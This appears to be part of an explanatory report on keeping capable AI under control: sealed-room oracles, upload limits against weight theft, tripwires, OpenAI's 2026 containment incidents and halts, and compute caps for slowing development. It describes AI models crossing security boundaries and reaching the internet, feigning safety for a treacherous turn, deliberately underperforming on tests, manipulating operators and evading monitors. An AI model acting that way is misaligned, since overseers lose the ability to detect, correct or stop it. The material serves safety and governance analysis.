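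The operator remains the weak point. The AI is rewarded for satisfying the operator, so its answers need to be correct only as far as the operator can tell. It may also flatter or threaten the operator to get more reward, since the room does not stop it from affecting the person inside. Cohen and colleagues regard wrong answers as a failure that people can fix by trial and error, for example by asking the AI in the next episode for the best argument against its last proposal. That seems right for proposals that people can easily test. It is less reassuring if the operator leaves with a design for a new medicine or computer chip, because what the design does after the episode ends has no effect on the AI's reward. Answers that come with a checkable proof avoid the problem, but most designs have no such proof.

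### A predictor with no goals

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes building an AI that has no goals in the world. One part of this "Scientist AI" generates theories that could explain the available data, and the other uses those theories to answer questions with probabilities.

The system is supposed to weigh several theories by their probability instead of relying on the most likely one. Suppose there is a 90 percent chance that a theory implying a new drug is harmless is correct, and a 10 percent chance that the correct theory is one implying the drug harms half of all patients. A system that uses only the likelier theory would report no risk, while one that weighs both would put the chance of harm to a given patient at 0.1 × 0.5, or 5 percent.

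The plan also borrows from the counterfactual oracle. The Scientist AI can make its predictions about an imagined world in which it does not exist or has no effect, so that it cannot steer an election by forecasting the result. Bengio and colleagues expect the system to become safer with more computing power, which would bring it closer to the single best solution to its training problem. They argue that today's systems tend to become less safe with more computing power. They propose using the Scientist AI for scientific research, for work on building smarter AI safely, and as a guardrail that blocks another AI's proposed action if it estimates that the risk of harm is too high.

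*The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes agency as a combination of affordances, goal-directedness and intelligence, each of which can vary in degree. It proposes limiting affordances and goal-directedness while increasing intelligence. A low-bandwidth oracle mainly limits affordances, while the sealed-room agent and the counterfactual oracle depend mostly on limiting what the AI has an incentive to pursue.

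Since then, *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio and fifteen co-authors, 2026) has argued that the constraints that make such a predictor accurate also penalise coordinated deception. According to LawZero, the organisation where Bengio and several co-authors do this work, the argument covers the risk that the predictor develops hidden goals. The argument rests on assumptions and does not cover deliberate misuse or isolated honest mistakes.

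It also does not stop anyone from easily building an agent around the predictor. A short program can list some possible actions, ask the predictor which one would most probably make the most money, carry it out, and repeat. The whole system then pursues a goal with all of the predictor's intelligence, even though the predictor itself has no goals. LawZero says its current research directions include agentic extensions.

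Competition also pushes companies to widen what their systems can output. Bengio and colleagues observed in early 2025 that the leading companies were concentrating on general-purpose agents, because agents can do many of the jobs that people do. A company that kept its best model in a sealed room with one operator would lose customers to a rival whose model writes and runs code. Each step from a list of answers to free text, and then to direct control of a computer, makes the product more useful, so companies have a reason to take it without any pressure from an adversary. This may be the most likely way for a narrow channel to fail, and a theorem about the narrow system gives no protection after its owners have widened it.

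### Limiting how fast data can leave

Companies already use one kind of narrow channel for a different purpose, which is to prevent theft of a model's weights. Weights are the learned numbers that make a model work, and anyone who has a copy can run the model without the developer's safeguards. Because the weights are enormous files, Redwood Research's *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* proposes capping the total amount of data that can leave the computers that hold them. If separate, simple equipment enforces the cap, it holds even when an attacker completely controls those computers.

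*Using an LLM perplexity filter to detect weight exfiltration* (2024) considers a limit of one gigabyte of unfiltered data a day. At that rate, copying two terabytes of weights would take 2,000 days, or about five and a half years. Superior intelligence does not let an attacker send more data than the connection can carry.

A more capable attacker may need to extract fewer gigabytes. Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) found in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* that attackers could shrink weights by a factor of 16 to 100 with little loss. The delay from keeping outputs narrow matters mainly because it gives defenders time to notice the theft, and we assume here that they have a 2 percent chance of noticing each day.

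| Compression | Days to copy two terabytes | Chance that nobody notices |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2,000 | practically zero |
| 16 times | 125 | 8% |
| 100 times | 20 | 67% |

The limit holds in every row, but better compression can make a nearly hopeless theft likely to succeed. Defenders who rely on such a limit have to guess how far an adversary could compress the weights, and a more capable adversary may well compress them further than the published figure.

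Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* announced limits of this kind in May 2025, along with the release of Claude Opus 4. The company called them preliminary and more experimental than its other new security measures. It expected to lower the limits over time until an attacker would find it very difficult to get the weights out before somebody noticed, even after breaking into much of the rest of the company's systems. The work had already forced its staff to find out how data was leaving those systems. Anthropic thought it might eventually have to keep weights on networks with no outside connection, and OpenAI has since taken its frontier training off the live internet. Anthropic's standard did not aim to stop national intelligence services or sophisticated insiders, let alone a superintelligence.

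A company cannot limit output to less than its customers need. *Text compression can help secure model weights* estimates that OpenAI sends out about a terabyte of text a day and that a frontier model is also about a terabyte. At that rate, an attacker who took over the whole connection could copy the model in a day.

Compression can help the defenders by letting them lower the limit on outgoing data. The company keeps copies of a weaker model, whose loss it could accept, both inside and outside the protected computers. The weaker model predicts each next word, and the protected computers send only enough information to correct its predictions. A word to which the weaker model gave a 90 percent probability takes about 0.15 bits (−log₂ 0.9). With weaker models trained on particular subjects, the researchers shrank samples of chatbot conversations to about 9 percent of their size. If OpenAI's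 terabyte shrank as much, the company could lower its limit enough that copying the model would take 11 days instead of one.

In a post, Redwood Research guessed that there was a 25 percent chance of cheaply securing model weights against anyone who did not physically break into the data centre, and a 60 percent chance that serious work on compression and limits would at least be a useful line of defence. The post also points out that an attacker may not need to steal the weights, because they could run the model where it is. An AI that wanted to cause harm might do the same.

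An output limit strict enough to hinder the theft of a model's weights still allows a great deal of text through. One gigabyte holds about as much text as a thousand long novels, so an AI under such a limit would have ample room to persuade an employee or send instructions to an accomplice.

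## Tripwires and halts at OpenAI in 2026

A company that lets an AI write text, run code or use other software cannot block every harmful use of those abilities in advance, but it can set tripwires that detect signs of trouble and trigger a preset response. OpenAI relied on several in 2026 and published enough about them to show which parts worked.

A simple tripwire might use a meter on a company's outgoing internet connection as its sensor. The threshold is the reading at which the company acts, say ten gigabytes in an hour, and the response is a switch that cuts the connection and pages an engineer. All three parts have to work, since an accurate meter doesn't help if the switch is stuck.

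The threshold is a compromise between missing real problems and raising false alarms. If a company runs 10,000 harmless jobs a day and its sensor wrongly flags 1 percent of them, staff get 100 false alarms a day and will soon start to ignore them. An adversary who understood this could cause harmless-looking alarms on purpose. If the company raises the threshold until it gets one false alarm a week, staff will take each alarm seriously, but an AI can do more before setting one off.

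Against a cleverer opponent, a tripwire is more promising than a wall because it only has to detect one effect of an unforeseen plan in time, rather than stop the plan itself. Very different plans often share an effect. For example, an AI stealing its own weights and an AI hiring somebody to run errands for it both have to send data out. Longer plans also give the tripwire more chances to detect them. If a plan takes five steps and the tripwire has an independent 20 percent chance of catching each, it catches at least one with probability 1 − 0.8^5, or about 67 percent.

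### What the intruder knows

Suppose a warehouse's cameras detect 99 percent of intruders who enter by the front door, 90 percent by the window and 20 percent by the cellar. An intruder who knows the layout uses the cellar and has a 20 percent chance of being detected. One who has to guess has an average chance of (99 + 90 + 20)/3, or about 70 percent.

If the owner improves the window camera from 90 to 99 percent, the guesser's risk of being caught rises to 73 percent, but the informed intruder's stays at 20 percent. To raise the informed intruder's risk, the owner has to improve the weakest entrance, and there may be an entrance the owner has never noticed.

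The owner can partly get around it by watching for something every intruder has to do. Suppose all intruders have to carry the goods across the yard, where a sensor detects half of the intruders, independently of the cameras.

| Entrance | Detection by camera alone | With the yard sensor |
|---|---|---|
| Front door | 99% | 99.5% |
| Window | 90% | 95% |
| Cellar | 20% | 60% |
| One the owner doesn't know about | 0% | 50% |

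The yard sensor is worse than two of the cameras, but it helps most in situations the owner didn't foresee. It would help less if one trick, such as cutting the power, defeated both it and the cameras.

In this example, secrecy about the layout accounts for the difference between 20 and 70 percent. A far more capable adversary will probably work out much of the layout, and an AI may learn it during training. If its developer penalises everything that sets off an alarm, the AI may learn where the sensors are instead of learning to behave well.

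### The "Critical" threshold

AI companies also use a slower kind of tripwire called a capability threshold, a level of ability, measured by tests, at which a developer has promised to act. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI does not release a model that reaches the "High" threshold until it has sufficiently reduced the risks. If a model reaches the "Critical" threshold, OpenAI must also reduce the risks during development, even if it never plans to release the model.

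When a model crosses a tripwire, an internal advisory group recommends safeguards, OpenAI's leaders decide whether to adopt them, and a committee of the board oversees the leaders. The leaders who would have to order a costly halt therefore also help decide whether the company needs one.

Nolan (2026), in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has*, explains what "Critical" means for cybersecurity. A model qualifies if it can find unknown flaws in many well-defended systems and build working attacks on them without help, or if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target given only a general goal. OpenAI's policy was to "halt further development" of such a model until the company had specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard.

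In 2026 OpenAI's models crossed isolation or security boundaries several times. The incidents included one at an Australian Medicare statistics portal in June, one during cybersecurity tests in July, when the models reached the AI company Hugging Face, and one in a training run on 20 September. The July incident involved GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had just released, and a more capable unreleased model. OpenAI was treating GPT-5.6 as High, one level below Critical, and the incident started an argument about the threshold.

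Tyler Johnson, who founded the watchdog group the Midas Project, told Nolan that on a plain reading the models had reached Critical, since they had worked on their own for a weekend. But he said this could be disputed, because the definition refers to flaws "of all severity levels" and it was unclear whether the models had shown they could handle the most severe kind. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network said that if what happened in July did not count as Critical, OpenAI needed to say much more about how the threshold worked. OpenAI did not answer specific questions about the threshold but promised a technical report.

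Critics and OpenAI had already argued about the wording in February, after GPT-5.3-Codex became the first OpenAI model to reach High for cybersecurity. The critics said OpenAI had left out safeguards against misbehaviour that its policy required. OpenAI replied that it needed them only if the model could also work independently for long periods, and said GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown that it could. The July models reportedly worked on their own for days, so OpenAI would find it much harder to defend itself that way again.

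A definition like this one has to be interpreted, and here the interpreter was the company whose work a strict reading would have stopped. The models benefited from the ambiguity without having to do anything clever.

### The August pause

In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, OpenAI announced a partial halt to training. On 7 August it had concluded from preliminary evidence that an upcoming model, Astra, might have reached the Critical threshold. It had paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run remained on hold while it looked for evidence of good behaviour in smaller runs.

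OpenAI had already suspended some research runs right after the July incident: those in which frontier models could execute code or use tools with internet access. It let each type of work resume once it judged that work safe. In mid-August, a significant number of Astra jobs were still waiting to move to more secure computers. The company wrote of "great cost and delays" to its research.

The threshold changed OpenAI's behavior before the model was released. But the company only slowed down, continuing smaller-scale training and the Astra jobs that met the new security rules. The promise to halt was also weaker than it sounds. Read literally, it allowed the halt to end once OpenAI had specified suitable safeguards, which is easier than showing that they work.

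The timing is more worrying, because a capability threshold is supposed to give warning before a dangerous ability causes an incident. If the outside experts are right about July, at least one model crossed the threshold before OpenAI's tests showed that it had. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that OpenAI is rewriting the framework, most of which dates from 2023, when many of the dangers it covers were still theoretical.

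Anthropic said in August that its guardrails prevented the kind of misbehaviour that might require pausing training. But according to SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls Model Security With Sandboxing, 30-Minute Alerts, and Training Pauses*, Anthropic and Meta had reported incidents similar to OpenAI's. Anthropic later delayed a training run of its own.

### Runs without a sensor

A plan that takes days should be fairly easy for a tripwire to catch, but before August, OpenAI did not monitor every run in which a model could use tools. It concentrated on models that its staff were using and on frontier reinforcement learning, which it considered the riskiest work. The July tests were evaluations, so they belonged to neither group. OpenAI had focused its monitoring where it expected the most dangerous combination of ability and access, and had apparently underestimated what a model could do during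 a test.

The August rules cover all evaluations and reinforcement learning with tools, for models at least as capable as Sol. Astra must be monitored whenever it uses tools. In the new system, simple detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token, which is a word or part of a word, and pass anything suspicious to automated investigators that use more computing. These examine what the model did, any available written reasoning and the whole sequence of events. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring adds about 20 percent to the computing needed to run the monitored models.

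OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after its monitoring detects concerning activity. If monitoring indicates that the model has probably violated a critical security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams. They are expected to pause the work unless they can show conclusively within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. This rule sensibly puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to continue, so the work stops if the teams are unsure. But a persuasive AI could still have up to an hour before the pause, and the rule gives it a reason to make its activity look like a false alarm.

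The sensor that reads a model's written reasoning depends on that reasoning being honest. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) notes research showing that written reasoning does not always reflect a model's real motives or goals. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, said the company knew this and had designed its training to minimise the chance that models would learn to lie in their reasoning. The detectors of internal activity depend less on what the model writes, but they still have to recognise how a harmful intention is represented inside a network, and a new kind of model may represent it differently.

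OpenAI also expects AI models to do most security work soon, including defence against other models. This matches Carlsmith's hope of getting help from weaker or more specialised AIs. Monitors could then improve along with the systems they monitor, provided they do not share the faults they are meant to detect.

It is less clear who will set and review the thresholds. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, describes a Financial Times report that OpenAI had in July disbanded the team that assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI says the team still exists.

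### The alert of 20 September

The September incident was a much better test because this time a sensor was in place. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment, and its kill switch* (2026), the monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. An automatic shutdown should have followed but failed. The run continued for another two and a half hours until somebody stopped it by hand.

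The sensor raised the alert in half the time OpenAI had allowed, and nearly 90 percent of the delay came afterwards. Even without the automatic shutdown, the August rule required a pause within 30 minutes unless staff could show that the alarm was false. The person who acknowledged the alert may have assumed that the automatic shutdown had already stopped the run. Whatever the reason, the failure was ordinary, and better maintenance or a drill might have caught it.

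OpenAI had made a safety case for this run, meaning a structured, evidence-based argument that the risk was acceptable. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models after agent bypasses internet* (2026) quotes OpenAI's statement, which gives two of its assumptions, that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. The model did reach the internet, and monitoring detected it. This is the best evidence from 2026 that a tripwire can work when restrictions fail, because the alert came even though OpenAI had overlooked the gap in its restrictions.

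OpenAI stopped that run and then paused all other training and evaluation of its most capable models, as well as any use of them with tools. It promised to resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*). The company also said it expected to have to pause again. The wider pause came about five days after the incident and hours after OpenAI disclosed that it was reviewing other cases, in which its agents had acted unexpectedly while searching federal government websites.

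OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, argues that developers should have to document safety in a structured way before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It treats a full safety case, as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear power, as a goal. The September run shows why the documents also need to cover the response to a detected problem. A safety case that relies on monitoring is incomplete without evidence that someone has tested the off switch.

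People outside the company found out much more slowly. OpenAI's agent breached the Australian Medicare portal in June, but the government did not hear about it until September. OpenAI says it found no evidence that the agent had accessed individual patient records. An alarm that alerts only the company protects its training runs better than it protects anyone else. Only the portal's owners could fix the portal, and a warning that takes around three months is useless for limiting damage.

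### Stopping a job in 35 seconds

On 9 November the company described a replacement for the response that had failed. OpenAI's *Control Room* presents a central system that tracks every job using a model on its research computers and can stop the model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026) explains the steps:

1. Monitoring models examine what the model in a job is thinking and doing. Depending on the risk, they alert staff or pause the job directly.
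2. To stop a job, the monitoring system sends the job's ID to Control Room, which marks it as terminated.
3. The next time the job asks for output from the model, the software that runs the model checks whether the job still has permission. It finds that the job does not, and refuses.

The delay arises because that software briefly stores earlier permissions instead of checking afresh every time. OpenAI wants to make the halt immediate.

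If this system had been in place in September, the model could have lost its ability to act about 19 minutes after the trouble began, instead of nearly three hours after. Detecting the problem would have taken most of those 19 minutes. Even the 35 seconds before a halt takes effect can be a long time for a fast AI. In that time, 500 copies each writing 100 words a second would produce 1.75 million words.

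Control Room's best feature is that if it fails, or if somebody switches it off or tampers with it, the software refuses all requests until the system is working again. Train brakes work in a similar way, since air pressure holds them off and a burst hose stops the train. An AI that disabled Control Room would therefore only halt itself. When the automatic stop failed in September, by contrast, the run continued, which would give an adversary a reason to attack the stop.

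The halt also doesn't depend on outwitting the AI, because a model cannot produce anything unless a computer runs it. But it works only on computers that check for Control Room's permission. It could not stop a stolen copy running elsewhere or an ordinary program the model had started on somebody else's machine, and it cannot retract a message that has already been sent. An adversary could also try to make Control Room report that a terminated job still had permission, which is harder to notice than an outage. Finally, someone will order a halt only if a sensor goes off or a person becomes suspicious.

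### An AI that waits

The main objection to tripwires is what Bostrom called the treacherous turn in *Superintelligence*. An AI with hostile goals behaves well while it is weak, because people would shut it down or retrain it if they knew what it wanted. Once it is too strong for them to stop, it acts on its real goals. If it has a 10 percent chance of success today and expects a 90 percent chance in a year, it has a strong reason to wait, unless it thinks its developer will probably replace it first.

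Good behaviour is weak evidence that a capable AI is safe. Suppose people put the chance that an AI is hostile at 10 percent. If a hostile AI would carelessly set off an alarm in 30 percent of months, six months without an alarm reduce that chance to about 1.3 percent. If it is capable enough never to set off an alarm before it is ready, the chance stays at 10 percent after six quiet months, or even sixty.

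Acting on alarms can make this worse. After the September incident, OpenAI decided not to resume training the model involved and planned a new run with improvements. That decision seems right, but a company that repeatedly discards models that set off alarms will end up with models that don't, and some of those may just be better at avoiding detection.

The incidents of 2026 provide little evidence about an AI of this kind. The models were trying to complete a test in July and answer a research question in September, and do not seem to have been waiting for anything. The sensor that worked on 20 September caught a system that was probably making little effort to hide from it.

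Capability thresholds are especially vulnerable to the treacherous turn because an AI can fail a test on purpose. Apollo Research's *Towards Safety Cases For AI Scheming* (2024) defines "scheming" as AI systems hiding their true abilities and objectives while covertly pursuing goals their developers did not intend.

In an invented example, a model completes 16 percent of a set of coding tasks when its developer describes them as research on making AI more capable. When the developer describes equally hard tasks as safety research, the model covertly underperforms and completes only 10 percent.

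This isn't necessarily part of a treacherous turn, since training might have given the model a bad habit. But anyone who saw only the lower score would underestimate the model's ability by more than a third, and might see no sign that it was holding back.

Testers can also miss abilities that a model isn't hiding. In *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, a post about the framework's first version, the blogger thezvi argued that no team can draw out everything the public will later get a model to do, so developers should set thresholds with a margin. If tests might show 10 when the real figure is 16, a company that wants to act at 16 has to act at 10. A margin works if the shortfall has a known limit. But an AI that fails on purpose can choose how badly to fail, so no margin is certain to be enough.

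A developer can look for deliberate failure by giving a model matched tasks under different descriptions. This method does not depend on the model being honest about its motives. It can expose a model that treats the two descriptions differently, but not one that holds back equally on both.

### Sensors on electricity and network traffic

The best reply to Bostrom's objection is to measure things that an AI has trouble faking. An AI can write misleading reasoning or deliberately fail a test, but it cannot compute without electricity or send data without using a connection. Suppose a company has approved a job on 100 chips that draw at most one kilowatt each, and the job is supposed to be idle overnight. If a meter that covers only those chips shows them drawing 40 kilowatts during the night, they are doing work that nobody approved, whatever the job's own records show. The meter should be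 a separate device that the AI's computers cannot reach, because a capable AI might otherwise change the reading.

After September, OpenAI took its frontier training off the live internet. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) reports that a training job now stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet. Banning all traffic makes network sensors much simpler, because any contact is reason enough to stop and nobody has to judge what the model intended or whether the traffic looks unusual. OpenAI's strongest models also keep testing the barrier, so the company can find gaps without waiting for an incident.

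However, physical sensors cannot tell good work from bad. A power meter would read about the same whether a model wrote a sound safety report or a subtly flawed one. A company that sells a chatbot also cannot set its traffic threshold at zero. It has to decide which of its millions of outgoing messages are suspicious, and an AI that understands the company's customers can make its own messages look like ordinary customer traffic.

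These sensors also cannot reveal what an AI is planning while it behaves well. They can help once it starts to act, if the action takes long enough and leaves a physical trace. Moving a terabyte through a capped connection, for example, might take days, which leaves plenty of time for a 35-second halt. But an AI that only needs to send an engineer one persuasive email can finish before any meter shows an unusual reading.

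## Slowing the growth of the adversary's capability

Slowing AI development limits the capability gap, whereas a sealed room or a tripwire leaves the AI as capable as it was. A smaller gap keeps other defences useful. Patching, for example, helps a good deal against a modest attacker but hardly at all against a much better one. If slower development keeps attackers at the modest level for another year, patching stays useful during that time.

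The value of a delay depends on what people finish in the meantime. Suppose a company needs 18 months to move its critical systems to verified software and expects a dangerous model in 15 months. A three-month delay would let it finish in time, but a one-month delay would still leave it exposed for two months.

People also have to slow AI development before AI becomes far more capable than humans. They can cancel a weak model's training without resistance from the model, whereas a superintelligence could oppose their attempts to restrain it, and copies of it may already exist elsewhere. But people can also slow down too early. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argues that slowing down made little sense in 2023, because the models of the time were too weak for people to learn much from them about the dangers of capable ones. He compares studying them to studying human psychology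 by experimenting on bacteria. He thinks people can learn enough from today's models that an extra year or two of alignment work could greatly reduce the risk.

### Anthropic's six weeks

By September, Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, was convinced that AI companies must slow down, partly because AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer. This was mainly because AI was helping to build its own successors. The July incident at OpenAI had also persuaded him that a more capable group of agents that was no better aligned could do catastrophic damage.

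On 30 November, Amodei announced Anthropic's plans in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). He still calls a full stop to AI development infeasible and undesirable, because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and because AI has great benefits. But he says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

Anthropic postponed the pretraining of its next model, the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data, by at least six weeks, from November to January. According to the explanation reproduced in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), Anthropic wanted time to improve the security around the model's weights and the model's alignment, and no incident had prompted the decision. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are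 rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical staff from capabilities teams to safety work (Rojas, 2026, *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*).

Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it to help make later models more capable. Amodei calls this an experiment and proposes a law that would make frontier companies wait 60 to 90 days. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds 14 days hopelessly inadequate. He had earlier compared AI development to driving at 90 km/h in thick fog near the edge of the Grand Canyon, and he now likens Anthropic's offer to slowing down to 85 km/h.

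One reader of StanislavKrym's post asked whether the training delay was real, since Anthropic might have just finished pretraining some models and be about to use its computers for later stages of training anyway. Nobody can tell from the announcement alone. The outside evaluators who have begun working inside Anthropic may be able to check, because they have roughly the same access as employees.

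### How six weeks shrinks to three days

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, modelled how long the training delay would push back dangerous capabilities. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) reports a median of only 2 to 3 days, though Lifland thinks the true figure is slightly higher.

The number is so small because Anthropic's research continues during the six weeks. Its computers can still run experiments, and the postponed run will benefit from what the researchers learn. Anthropic does lose six weeks of the new model's help. As a hypothetical example, if the new model would make research 6 percent faster than the current one does, losing it for 42 days sets research back by 0.06 × 42, or about 2.5 days.

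The estimate covers only the postponed run. It leaves out the transfer of staff, which should also slow capabilities research, and whatever Anthropic achieves with the time. For example, better security might prevent a rival from stealing the weights, and such a theft could easily save the rival much more than three days.

The 14-day wait should do more, because it applies to every new frontier model. If Anthropic kept the wait in place, Lifland expects it would postpone AI that fully automates AI research by about two weeks, and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the AI Futures Project's model to estimate that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days and a 60-day wait by 126. The delays are no longer than this because researchers carry on with the best model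 already in use, which is only slightly worse.

A much simpler model shows how the delays add up. Suppose research speed is proportional to the ability A of the AI that helps with it, and that without any wait A would grow by a factor of e, about 2.7, every 100 days. With a wait of τ days, today's research depends on the ability of τ days ago:

dA/dt = 0.01 × A(t − τ).

With a wait of τ days, A still grows exponentially, but at a daily rate g that satisfies g = 0.01 × e^(−gτ). The rate is 0.01 with no wait, 0.0088 with a 14-day wait and 0.0067 with a 60-day wait. A twentyfold increase then takes about 300, 339 and 448 days, so the two waits add about 39 and 148 days. The delay is longer than the wait because the wait applies roughly once each time A grows by a factor of e, which happens about three times in a twentyfold increase.

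Neither wait would buy the extra year or two that Amodei hopes for, as Gould and Bostock point out.

### AI that does AI research

Anthropic's wait is aimed at a feedback loop in which better AI speeds up the research that produces the next AI. Whether the loop accelerates depends on how quickly progress gets harder compared with how much AI speeds up research. Suppose each doubling of AI's ability takes 50 percent more research than the one before. If a doubling also makes research twice as fast, the next doubling takes 75 percent as long (1.5/2). After a first doubling in 12 months, the next takes 9 months and the one after that less than 7. If a doubling makes research only 1.2 times as fast, the next takes 125 percent as long (1.5/1.2), and progress slows down.

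The loop has clearly started. In September Amodei wrote that AI was beginning to speed up its own development across the industry.

The research group METR estimated that progress at Anthropic had become about twice as fast as its historical rate, with 1.3 to 3 times plausible, and guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80 percent of the current acceleration. This led the AI Futures Project to change its forecasts. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), all the forecasters expect that AI will probably be able to replace a company's human AI researchers in 2027, unless somebody deliberately slows development. Even their most aggressive earlier forecast had given less than a 4 percent chance of so much AI-driven acceleration by November. The group's modelling also produced the estimates of delay, so those could be well off too.

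Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, thinks such forecasts are far too fast. He compared the length of the tasks that AI completes 80 percent of the time inside companies with the length that benchmarks suggest. The benchmark-based figure was 33 times OpenAI's internal one and 41 times Google's. A lower starting point might only delay the same acceleration. Naam's stronger evidence against the forecasts is that OpenAI's figure grew much more slowly from June to October than they imply.

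Part of the answer may be that some research is hard to check. ronbodkin (2026), in *AI Takeoff*, distinguishes judging whether a result from a small experiment will hold up in a large model from judging whether the experiment measures what people really want from the model. A company can test the first, so AI can learn it quickly, but the second takes much longer to find out. If AI improves equally fast at both, ronbodkin's model predicts AI better than top experts at nearly everything in June 2027. If AI improves at the second kind of judgement one-sixth as fast, the date moves to February 2029. This assumption about relative speed, which nobody has measured well, changes the forecast by 20 months, far more than Anthropic's wait would.

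### Whether a shortage of chips holds the loop back

Researchers need computing power to test their ideas, and automating the researchers does not produce more chips. Economists describe such situations with formulas like

Y = (½ L^ρ + ½ C^ρ)^(1/ρ),

where Y is the speed of research, L is the amount of research labour, C is the computing power available for experiments, and ρ measures how easily one can replace the other. Start with L = C = 1 and let AI increase L a hundredfold. If ρ is close to 0, research becomes about 10 times as fast. If ρ is −1, it becomes 1.98 times as fast, and no amount of further labour would get it past 2.

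Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, used data on four AI companies to try to estimate how easily labour can replace computing power. They found that it could do so readily in their basic model, but hardly at all if they assumed that useful experiments had to grow along with the largest models.

People who expect a fast loop say that automated researchers would choose better experiments, run smaller ones, and get more out of each chip. Sceptics reply that some methods work in small models but fail in large ones, so researchers would still have to run expensive large tests. The acceleration at Anthropic does not settle this, because AI companies have also been getting more chips. ronbodkin's model, for example, assumes that computing power grows by about 180 percent a year.

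A cap on computing power for research should slow capability growth whether experiments or labour are the main bottleneck. Experiments and automated researchers both need computing power, so the cap limits how many of each a company can run.

### Capping research and checking the cap

In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose capping the share of computing power that a company uses for capabilities research. In their example, the cap lowers that share from 64 to 19 percent. The share used to serve customers rises from 19 to 51 percent, so the company can still sell the use of its chips, and the share for other research, such as safety, nearly triples. They estimate that a stricter cap of 15 percent, starting in January 2027, would delay an intelligence explosion (a runaway feedback loop in AI development) by about a year.

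| Measure | What it delays | Estimated delay | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| One training run postponed by six weeks | dangerous capabilities | 2–3 days | Lifland |
| 14-day wait for every new model | full automation of AI research | 2 weeks | Lifland |
| 14-day wait for every new model | superintelligence | 37 days | Gould and Bostock |
| 60-day wait for every new model | superintelligence | 126 days | Gould and Bostock |
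| 60- to 90-day wait for every new model | full automation of AI research | 2 months | Lifland |
| 15 percent cap on capabilities research | intelligence explosion | 1 year | Larsen and Dean |

The rows are only roughly comparable because the estimates concern different milestones. Even so, the cap looks much more powerful than the wait. *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (elifland and romeo, 2026) rates the two about equally good, with a slight preference for caps. Ideally, it would have both used, because caps slow research immediately, whereas waits have more effect in the long run.

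Enforcing a cap requires knowing what the chips are used for. In the full version of Dean and Larsen's (2026) proposal, each company would keep a database of its jobs, recording for example the chip hours each job took, who ran it, and which model and data it used. The company would sort the jobs into categories and publish the totals, and an independent auditor would check them. Dean and Larsen concede that the basic version would not withstand a company under strong pressure to cheat. With extra measures, they think the error could be about 6 percent. If that meant 6 percent of all computing power went to hidden research, a company under a 15 percent cap might be using 21 percent.

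A waiting period needs the same audits. Lifland (2026) points out in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* that a company could break almost any limit on research by using computers that nobody monitors. For example, it could promise not to do research with its newest model and then do it on an unlisted cluster.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has suggested instead that developers agree not to go below a certain perplexity until they understand and can monitor their models well enough. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better. A model that on average gives the correct next word a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, support the idea but warn that developers could cheat. For example, a developer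 could build an extremely capable model that never used the letter Z, and its perplexity on ordinary text would be very high. Pachocki himself notes that the limit would also miss improvements from later stages of training.

### How long a fixed cap lasts

Better methods let developers train an equally capable model with less computing power, so a fixed cap on the size of training runs gets weaker every year. If a dangerous model now needs R times as much computing power as the cap allows, and the requirement halves every h months, the cap works for

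T = h × log₂ R months.

*Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimated that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance had halved about every 8 months, with a range of 5 to 14. At that rate, a compute cap set at one hundredth of the dangerous level would last about 53 months, the time needed for 6.64 halvings. But the paper's data ended in 2023, before AI was doing much of the research, and the requirement may be falling faster now. If the pace has doubled, the same cap would last about 27 months.

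| Computing power needed today, relative to the cap | Halves every 16 months | Every 8 months | Every 4 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 4.4 years | 2.2 years | 1.1 years |
| 100 times | 8.9 years | 4.4 years | 2.2 years |
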